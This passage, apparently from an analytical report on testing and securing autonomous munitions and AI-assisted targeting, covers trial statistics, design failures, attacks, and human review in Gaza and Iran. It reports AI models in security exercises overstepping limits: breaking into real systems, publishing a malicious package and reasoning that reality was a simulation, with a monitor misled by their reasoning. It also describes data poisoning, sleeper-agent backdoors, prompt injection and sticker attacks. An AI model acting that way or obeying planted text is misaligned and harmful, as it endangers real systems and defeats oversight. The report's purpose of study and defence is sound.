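The history of Aegis supports the first point. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued in the 1970s for a display that showed how quickly an aircraft was climbing or descending. The designers left it out, so crews had to compare readings taken at different moments and calculate the change themselves during a battle. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. The missing display would matter whether the reassigned track number misled the crew or, in another explanation, they read falling range figures as falling altitude.

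Ding also examines the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017 after its crew lost track of which station controlled the propellers. Ten sailors died. The ship had touch-screen steering, and when the Navy later surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Ding contrasts this with the Kabul airlift of 2021, when an Air Force software team that worked closely with users kept the flight-planning program running through 2,627 flights and fixed one outage within 12 hours.

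This is good evidence that design decisions contributed to these accidents, and weaker evidence about how much the waterfall method raises the risk in general. Ding deliberately chose accidents that the rival theories seemed to explain well, which makes the test harder. But all three are accidents, so they can't show how many waterfall systems worked safely. The airlift lasted 17 days, and a software failure there could have stranded flights rather than launched a missile by mistake. Some of the testimony also comes from people looking back after a disaster. A congressional watchdog's report on Aegis is more persuasive because its investigators interviewed people before the *Vincennes* fired. They found that crews in sea trials could work out the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks in advance.

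Ding's argument means that some of the most useful questions the brigade can ask are about the people who designed the munitions' controls. If no officer tried the approval screen until the contractor had finished it, the brigade has little reason to trust a low rate of operator error reported in the contractor's paperwork.

### What trials can show

Suppose a munition has a chance p of striking a marked ambulance each time it meets one. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is

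(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers usually want to rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
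|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Showing that a munition strikes fewer than 1 in 1,000 marked ambulances takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. The sample contract for the river required the munitions to hold fire on 99 of 100 marked vehicles. A munition that barely met that requirement could still have a true failure rate of 4.7 percent, or about one ambulance in 21.

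When trials on this scale are impossible, people rely on judgement, which varies widely. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure with trials alone. It lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions after *Challenger*.

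The rule also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. If 2,900 of the 3,000 trials take place in clear weather and 100 in smoke, the upper bound for smoke is 3 percent. The trials set no bound for untested conditions, such as a mud-covered emblem. Eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Hours of flying elsewhere had not revealed the fault, because it depended on crossing that line.

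The same incident shows why tests on identical copies provide weaker evidence. All eight aircraft had the same fault, so the other seven offered no protection when the first failed. In a trial, showing one scene to 20 munitions with identical software may reveal a damaged camera, but testers learn little more about the software than they would from one munition. If they count this as 20 trials, they will claim more confidence than the evidence supports. To learn more about the software, they need new scenes, which at the river means different vehicles, angles and weather.

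In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), a US Joint Staff analyst, describes two checks that American weapon software should pass. Verification establishes whether the software meets its requirements, and validation establishes whether it operates as intended. In 1988, Aegis arguably passed the first but not the second. Hall calls for more simulation and experiments, which would make thousands of trials affordable, though a simulator tests software only under the conditions its programmers include, such as smoke and mud.

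Ding's remedy of frequent updates lets engineers fix problems that operators report, but it makes accident risk harder to estimate, because 3,000 clean trials cover only the version that was tested. After an update, the brigade needs to know which results still apply. With software that learns from data, a small change in training can alter behaviour that the engineers did not mean to change. A sensible compromise is to rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after every update and to use new munitions only on supervised missions until they have their own track record.

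### Behaviour that serves the task and not its purpose

The failures discussed so far were faults in equipment, design or understanding. Software that learns can also learn to complete its task in ways that defeat the task's purpose, because developers reward measurable success. The best-documented recent examples come from civilian AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. One attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems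 installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the incidents in July. The company then saw them mainly as operational failures, since the models' written reasoning regularly described the real internet as a simulation. Its investigators later reran the most serious incident, which involved the malicious package, from various points and changed the evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the history were much more likely to identify them as real. Anthropic concluded that the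 reasoning was biased towards whatever let the task continue, and that the models were reckless in pursuing it.

The incidents also show the limits of testing. The first three involved six runs among the roughly 141,000 transcripts Anthropic searched, or about 1 in 23,500. In a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution, the model from the most serious incident took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. Two newer models did so in 31 and 33 percent. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in ordinary use, because the software running Anthropic's exercise was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they called the setting simulated. Still, behaviour that is very rare on average can be common in one kind of situation, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included this one.

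Some of this applies to weapons. Armed forces also train and test software in simulators, where a wrong strike kills nobody. A planning program that is rewarded for stopping tanks could learn to treat every ambiguous vehicle as a tank. Officers who supervise such a program by reading its explanations may be misled in the same way as one of Anthropic's monitors. That monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions in the most serious incident when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 percent when it saw only the instructions, actions and results. The officer at the river should therefore look at the video of the vehicle before reading the program's reasons for nominating it.

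Other features of the incidents carry over only partly or not at all. The comparison applies to software that plans, such as the program that assigns munitions to vehicles, because a seeker that matches shapes does not generate arguments for ignoring a red cross. The models had broad access to computers for 10 to 34 hours, while a munition can do little more than fly, wait and dive. The testers had also asked for an attack, called the targets fictional and switched off the usual safeguards. No brigade would label real targets as fictional, though a crew could make a similar mistake by leaving a live weapon in training mode. The percentages describe particular models in particular exercises and cannot be used as failure rates for a weapon.

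The incidents also do not show AI systems turning against their developers. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts by the models to hide what they had done. However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has arranged for an outside group, METR, to investigate independently. The open connection does not fully explain the incidents either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

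Officers who test munitions may repeat what Anthropic now considers a mistake in training one of its models. The company had some early exercises that made a task impossible and rewarded the model for stopping. It left them out of the final training of the model behind the most serious incident, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy and partly because employees found the version trained without them more usable. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Officers may similarly prefer a munition that hits something to one that often holds fire, because the second looks less useful.

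The brigade can adapt the exercise by running trials with no lawful targets, only converted ambulances, lorries under tarpaulins and tanks whose crews have surrendered. The munitions should finish these trials without striking anything. If every test mission includes a tank to hit, testers won't learn what the software does when there is nothing it should attack.

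## Assessing attacks that change or stop the system

Accident rates from trials are a poor guide to deliberate attacks, but a reviewer can still work out which function each kind of attack would affect and whether anyone would notice.

| Attack | Function affected | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Communication and satellite navigation | The video freezes or the drone drifts, and the crew usually notices at once |
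| False position signals | Navigation, and any limit that depends on position | The munition reports a plausible but wrong position |
| Deceptive appearance | Finding and identifying targets | The munition ignores a tank or dives on a decoy, with no error message |
| Corrupted training data | Identifying targets | Trials look normal, but the software misjudges the objects the attacker chose |
| Hidden behaviour in a supplied model | Anything the model does | Trials look normal until a particular trigger appears |
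| Hostile text | Planning and recommending | The software produces a fluent recommendation that serves the enemy |

### Interference with signals and sensors

Jamming overwhelms a radio signal with noise. CSIS writes that most drones that lose contact with their operator this way fall out of the sky or drift off course. The brigade loses the munition, but at least it knows something went wrong.

Spoofing imitates the signals of navigation satellites so that a receiver calculates the wrong location. It can cause a munition to leave the area the brigade permitted, even when the code enforcing that limit works correctly. If false signals shift a munition's estimated position by two kilometres, it could search a village upstream while its log shows that it never left the crossing.

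A drone can also check its position with a camera. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that some Ukrainian long-range drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this technique in the 1980s. It works only if the ground still resembles the stored images, so snow or heavy shelling could make it less reliable.

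An attacker can deceive target-recognition software by changing how an object looks. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes work by the US Army Research Laboratory in which stickers on vehicles stopped software from recognising them as military targets, in both towns and forests. The article gives no success rate, but a civilian experiment does. In 2018 Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier identified it as a different sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. The software and the object were both different from those at the river, so the figure shows only that such attacks can work outdoors.

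According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, recognition software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, provided that engineers keep updating it with new battlefield data. But its performance can drop rapidly outside the conditions it was trained for, sometimes because of differences that people would consider irrelevant. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call this brittleness in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. An officer and a munition's software may therefore make different mistakes about the same decoy, which is a reason to use both when the communications link allows it.

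### Interference with data, models and text

An attacker can also act long before the battle. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies often train small recognition models on small sets of images, some of them from social media, and build on open-source vision software. This is fast and cheap, but an enemy could try to plant misleading images or tamper with a public model. A few bad images make up a larger share of a small dataset than of a large one.

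Training a model on more data does not remove the risk of poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of four sizes on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The models were small by current standards and the planted behaviour was harmless, but the result suggests that the percentage of a dataset someone has checked is a poor guide to its safety.

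Hidden behaviour can survive later training. For the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training against examples of it taught some models to recognise the trigger more precisely. For the brigade, this means that three thousand trials without a wrong strike are almost no evidence that a model won't misbehave when it sees a particular painted symbol, unless that symbol appeared in the trials.

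Hostile text threatens software built on language models, because these models take in instructions and information through the same channel. An attacker can hide a line in a document that instructs the model to ignore its task and do something else. Armed forces already process text that the enemy can write. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, takes in reports that civilians submit through chatbots, CSIS notes, and another Ukrainian tool extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages. When an agent summarises a thousand messages, a hostile one may alter the summary without appearing in it, so an officer who might have doubted the message may never see it.

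Anthropic has published figures for a civilian agent that operates a web browser. In August 2025 it ran 123 tests covering 29 kinds of attack. The hostile text succeeded in 23.6 percent of them, or 11.2 percent after the company added safeguards. By November it was reporting about 1 percent for a newer model, but an enemy can keep trying. If each message had an independent 1 percent chance of working, 100 messages would give the enemy a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

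### Where jamming makes autonomy the better choice

A piloted munition fails when the enemy cuts its link. An autonomous one keeps going, but the enemy may deceive it while nobody is watching. The choice between them depends on four numbers: the chance j that jamming cuts the link before impact, the chance d that deception makes an autonomous munition hit something protected, the cost L of a lost munition, and the cost W of a wrong strike. The expected costs per munition are

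piloted: j × L

autonomous: d × W

and the better choice flips where the two are equal, at j = dW/L.

For the river example, using invented figures, let L be 1, which covers losing the munition and failing to stop the tank. Suppose the commander considers a wrong strike 20 times as bad, and the chance of deception is 2 percent. The autonomous munition then has an expected loss of 0.4 (0.02 × 20), so it becomes the better choice once the chance of jamming exceeds 40 percent.

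| Chance of jamming | Chance of deception | Cost of a wrong strike | Piloted | Autonomous | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Piloted |
| 60% | 2% | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Autonomous |
| 60% | 4% | 20 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Piloted |
| 90% | 4% | 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Autonomous |
| 100% | 2% | 60 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Piloted |

In the last row, the brigade should not use autonomous munitions even though it is certain to lose every piloted one, because no amount of jamming justifies the switch when d × W is greater than L. No value of W makes an unlawful strike lawful, so the calculation is useful only for choosing among arrangements that already satisfy the law.

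The formula leaves out pilots' mistakes, which makes the piloted munition look better than it is, and decoys that waste a munition without hurting anyone, which does the same for the autonomous one. Suppose pilots with a working link hit something protected on 0.5 percent of flights, and decoys absorb 10 percent of autonomous munitions. The expected loss becomes 0.1 + 0.9j for the piloted munition and 0.5 for the autonomous one. The value of j above which the autonomous munition is the better choice rises only slightly, from 40 to 44 percent.

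For a munition that can work in both modes, the chance of jamming no longer matters once the link is lost, because the jamming has already happened. The munition should continue alone only if d × W is less than L, which at the river means a chance of deception below 5 percent.

The relevant figure is the chance of deception during that outage, which the enemy may have raised. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that a loitering munition may shift between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. If losing the link triggers the shift, whoever controls the jammer also decides when the officer stops supervising. The enemy could put out decoys, wait until ambulances are on the approach, and then start jamming. If that raised the chance of deception from 2 to 8 percent, the expected loss would be 1.6 from continuing and 1 from breaking off, so a brigade that relied on the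 average from all its flights would wrongly continue.

### How far Ukraine and Russia have automated targeting

The usual response to jamming in Ukraine has been to automate only the end of the attack. A pilot picks the target, and terminal guidance software steers the drone through the last stretch. UNITED24 Media describes systems that take over for the final several hundred metres, lock on to a vehicle or a person and continue despite heavy jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot says that a strike 20 kilometres away, on what appeared to be a Russian tank, would have been impossible without such help.

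This arrangement avoids much of the trade-off above. A person has looked at the target before the link fails, so for an attack to succeed, a decoy has to deceive that person or the software has to lose its lock and switch to something else nearby. The arrangement depends on the link lasting until the target comes into view.

Terminal guidance also accounts for most of the reported gain in accuracy. CSIS puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent for ordinary piloted drones and 70 to 80 percent for drones that navigate themselves to the target, which cuts the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. At the midpoints of these ranges, 20 munitions would score 3 hits without terminal guidance and 15 with it.

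The true gain may be smaller. The figures come from a CSIS study based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and they count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success. In 2024, a Ukrainian official gave a higher hit rate without AI, of 30 to 50 percent for most units, though as low as 10 percent for new pilots, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The official's rate of about 80 percent with AI was only a prediction, and would be double a starting rate of 40 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) also reports that guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit, but it relies on Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, so it is not independent evidence. One pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles moving over rough ground. Hit rates also do not measure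 how many misses struck protected people or objects.

Use has still grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, in a year when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. The title of the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) was still a fair summary in June 2025. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and engage targets by itself, but the source did not say how often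 an operator had chosen the target first.

The reports that Russia's V2U chooses its own targets come from Ukrainian military intelligence, according to the Ukrainian news site Liga's *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*. The drone carries only one satellite navigation module, which the agency takes as a sign that jamming has made satellites too unreliable. It navigates instead by comparing its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain. According to UNITED24 Media, an operator can also fly it manually over a mobile phone connection, using a Ukrainian SIM card. Nearly all public information about the drone comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) qualifies its account with "if these reports are true".

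A strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 provides better evidence. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas in the wreckage of Russian Molniya drones, and that the group of about six drones had transmitted no radio signals. The experts believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, and that the drone then picked its final target, such as propane tanks, from the types it had learned to recognise.

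The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end of the flight. They do not prove that the software chose the target, because a drone could also fly blindly to fixed coordinates. The account relies on the experts' reading of the drone's code for that claim. The reporters saw the computers in two other drones from the attack, but not the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

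These cases help explain how CSIS can call Russian drones fully autonomous while denying that anyone has fielded end-to-end autonomy. By "end-to-end", CSIS means that people give a drone a goal and it plans the route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target, and decides how to strike. Neither the V2U nor the Molniya seems to do all of that, since people load the terrain images and decide where to send the drones. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is much less demanding, and Russia has very probably used weapons that meet it. Both CSIS statements can therefore be true if "fully autonomous" refers to the final choice of target and not to the whole mission.

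Even in the Zaporizhzhia strike, it is not entirely clear how much the software chose. If the operator chose the petrol station and the software only chose which part of it to hit, the drone was similar to a homing missile that picks its own aim point. If the drone would have attacked propane tanks wherever it found them, it was choosing its own target within a class. In either case, nobody can call off a strike by a drone that has no antenna.

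It also makes defence harder. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the drones might evade conventional detectors. Jamming also does little against them, so defenders have to shoot them down, as Calibre Defence had predicted for the V2U.

### Design measures against attack

Independent sensors make deception harder. A Shahed-type drone that Ukraine shot down in 2025 carried a thermal camera, an antenna designed to resist spoofing and an onboard AI computer, according to TechSpot. Suppose a decoy fools a camera and a radar 10 percent of the time each. If the two fail independently and the munition attacks only when both agree, the decoy succeeds 1 percent of the time. But a full-size metal dummy might fool both for the same reason, which would raise the success rate towards 10 percent. A second camera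 adds little protection, because the same paint can deceive both cameras.

Requiring both sensors to agree also helps an enemy who wants to hide. If a disguise defeats each sensor 10 percent of the time, a tank escapes whenever either one misses it, which happens 19 percent of the time. The brigade should probably accept this risk, since another weapon may still stop the tank.

Signed updates protect the software on its way to the munition. The developer uses a secret key to attach a code to each update, and the munition installs the update only if the code matches. An enemy who alters the file cannot produce a valid code without the key. However, a signature proves only where an update came from. It does not detect images that someone corrupted before training or protect against a supplier who decides to alter the model or switch it off.

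Encryption is a separate protection that hides what the software contains. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its terrain images and learn what types of target it attacked. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their own software to slow copying. At the river, an enemy who recovered an unencrypted munition would learn that it looks for tracks and a gun turret, and could then disguise the turrets of real tanks or fit false ones to scrap vehicles. The brigade should test its munitions on the assumption that the enemy already knows this target profile.

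The default behaviour on lost contact follows from the calculation above. A munition could finish an attack on a vehicle that the officer had already selected if it has tracked the vehicle without a break. Otherwise, it could break off when the chance of deception might exceed 5 percent. The way it breaks off also needs to be designed, because a munition that flies home by satellite navigation can end up somewhere else if the position signals are false. Disarming itself over open ground may be safer. A backup link can also create a dependency, as in the V2U, whose manual mode runs over a phone network that its enemy owns.

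The last measure limits what one compromised component can order. The Defence Horizon Journal article distinguishes between securing an AI model and securing the whole system around it, and considers the first insufficient. Suppose hostile text takes over the program that nominates targets. If that program can launch all 20 munitions and change their limits, the enemy has gained control of 20 strikes. The brigade could instead divide the authority:

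| Component | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads messages and reports | Suggest vehicles for the list | Send any command to a munition |
| Nominating program | Assign a munition to a vehicle that the officer approved | Change the area, the strike cap or the target profile |
| Munition | Refuse an assignment outside its limits | Accept new limits without a valid signature from a second officer |

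When the system is divided this way, an attacker who controls the nominating program can mislead the officer but cannot launch anything. An attacker who controls the launch component can send munitions at the wrong vehicles, but each munition still checks its own camera and limits. Those checks have to use information that doesn't come from the nominating program. If the munition relies on that program to identify the vehicle as a tank, an attacker who controls the program can mislead the munition as well as the officer.

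Testers can measure this by giving a hostile team control of one component at a time and recording the worst strike the team can cause. The team should be free to study the defences and try again, because a fixed list of known attacks is a much easier test for a munition to pass. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* reports that, against language models, attacks that adapt after each attempt succeed far more often than simpler ones.

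## Testing whether human approval adds judgement

Dividing authority among components protects the brigade only if the officer who approves each vehicle can tell a good nomination from a bad one. Armed forces that use decision-support systems assume that approvers can do this when they argue that human approval ensures strikes reflect human intent. Reviewers can test this assumption by finding out what officers know when they approve a strike and how often they refuse strikes they should refuse.

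### What the software settles before anyone approves

At the river, the nominating program might show the officer a cropped image labelled "tank, 91 percent" and leave out a scout's report of ambulances nearby. If it ranks vehicles by confidence, a converted ambulance in plain view will appear above a half-hidden tank. Wood and colleagues warn that the way such systems frame a choice can weaken judgement, and that the systems may increase action bias, the tendency to act rather than wait.

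In classic automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. War on the Rocks (2026), a defence website, describes a problem that arises earlier in the process, when a workflow narrows the options before the commander knows there is a choice. It attributes this to institutions that prize speed, not to the software. Approval records will not reveal this problem, because a commander cannot refuse an option that was never shown.

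The number of targets nominated also matters. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, helped the US-Israeli campaign against Iran strike more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds, though each review could take longer because many people work in parallel and staff prepare some targets before a war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes lead to victory.

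A long list of targets can change what commanders want even if every target is lawful. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, compares a human process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day. The law of war allows attacks on such targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike them all. Shereshevsky argues that software removes this restraint, but presents the argument as theory and leaves open whether armies without the software would destroy less.

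### Experiments on trust and distrust

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of good reliance that excludes both, because it requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts all advice from a very accurate system will get good results even without that ability.

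The usual baseline is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. These changes include corrections as well as new mistakes. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

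In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the public in 9.0 percent, counting trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, according to a statistical model that adjusted for skill and other differences.

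Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than over-trust. This figure probably exaggerates distrust, because they counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. Their 516 cadet trials are about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included rounds where the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, and counted these as rejections. They acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

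People deferred far more on a much harder task. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people a rapid series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then asked them to recall how one image had been marked. A robot that described itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent. Those who reversed had initially been less confident, at 49 on a 100-point scale compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. The experiment was not designed to imitate military procedure, so its percentages cannot be applied to a targeting cell.

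The largest military experiment found that personnel distrusted strike recommendations from software. For *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky, who helped run the study, reports that participants were more willing to approve strikes recommended by human intelligence officers than by software, especially when many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that it is a single study with clear limitations.

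These results are more consistent than they first appear. Cadets who could check the aircraft rarely followed bad advice, while people relying on a blurred memory usually followed it. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues found in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that software labels made no significant difference in Australian shoot-or-don't-shoot simulations when the scenes were simple and participants trusted what they saw. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine civilian studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own field. People seem to defer most when they cannot check the advice, which is the usual position of an officer looking at a target that someone else has found.

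High stakes do not reliably make people more careful. The Israeli personnel became warier of software as the likely civilian toll rose. But in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a civilian experiment, participants accepted slightly more wrong advice when more was at stake, though the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who took longer to decide rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the correct advice.

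### A thousand nominations

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 30 percent of the errors. They approve the other 70 wrong targets. If they also approve all 900 valid targets, 970 strikes go ahead and 7.2 percent of them are wrong, compared with 10 percent without review.

A second team rejects 30 percent of nominations by rolling dice. It also approves 70 wrong strikes, but only 630 valid ones, so 10 percent of its strikes are wrong, exactly as without review. The two teams have the same catch rate, but only the first has exercised any judgement. A better measure is

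judgement = share of wrong nominations rejected − share of valid nominations rejected

The first team scores 30 points and the second scores zero. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring the two shares together for this reason. The same point limits what the Israeli experiment can show. Officers who approve fewer of a machine's nominations will approve fewer wrong ones, but they may be no better at telling which are wrong.

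Now let the review time vary. The catch rates below are invented, and the last two columns assume ten officers working for 12 hours.

| Time per target | Errors caught | Wrong strikes per 1,000 nominations | Nominations reviewed in 12 hours | Wrong strikes in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 10% | 90 | 21,600 | 1,944 |
| 2 minutes | 30% | 70 | 3,600 | 252 |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 40 | 720 | 29 |
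| 30 minutes | 80% | 20 | 240 | 5 |

Cutting the review from ten minutes to two lets the team handle five times as many nominations, but the team also approves nearly nine times as many wrong strikes, because it sees more wrong nominations and is more likely to approve each one.

More time helps reviewers catch an error only if they have information that reveals it. Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors come from an outdated database, and that reviewers check nominations against the same database. Reviewers who catch every other error will still approve those 40 wrong strikes, however long they take.

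### Records that would expose a rubber stamp

| Record | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to approval | Hard and easy cases take the same few seconds | Staff studied the targets earlier |
| Share approved | Nearly 100 percent | The software is very accurate |
| Sources opened | The officer approves without opening the video or reports | A colleague checked them |
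| Written reasons | The same sentence appears for many targets | The targets really are alike |
| Known errors | The officer rejects wrong targets no more often than valid ones | There are too few known errors to judge |

The approval rate is the easiest of these figures to collect and to misread. A team that approves 97 percent of nominations may have caught every error if 3 percent were wrong, or may have missed most of the errors if 10 percent were. To tell these cases apart, someone has to establish independently which nominations were wrong, by investigating a random sample of strikes afterwards or planting errors in the queue.

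Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a team catches 6 of 20 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 30 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percent. Catching 30 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 21 to 39 percent.

### Target nomination in Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. According to the legal journal *JUSTICE*, Israel's position is that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Mimran, a lawyer who has taken part in targeting deliberations, told SIGNAL Media that when a system locates a target, a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the expected military gain and the legality of the attack. Mimran said commanders may disregard Gospel's recommendations.

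The most serious allegation about these reviews is that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Schneier's post, cites reports of this and of Lavender identifying more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. At 20 seconds per name, ten officers would each need about 21 hours to get through 37,000 names, compared with more than 600 hours at ten minutes per name.

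Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders would accept. If so, the main human judgement was where to set the threshold, and reviewers who approved names on weak evidence may have been doing what their commanders wanted. The reviews would be no more careful for that, but automation bias would be a poor explanation for the deaths that followed.

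Neither side's account shows how much judgement the reviewers added. Mimran describes a procedure that lets commanders refuse, but this isn't evidence that they often did. An expert panel assessing a building with Gospel may also work very differently from an operator checking names from Lavender. Israeli records of review times, rejections and later-confirmed errors, broken down by system, would be better evidence than either account.

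### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A United Nations mission counted 157 and cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility in September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that the military's preliminary inquiry pointed to the United States, as did satellite images and verified videos.

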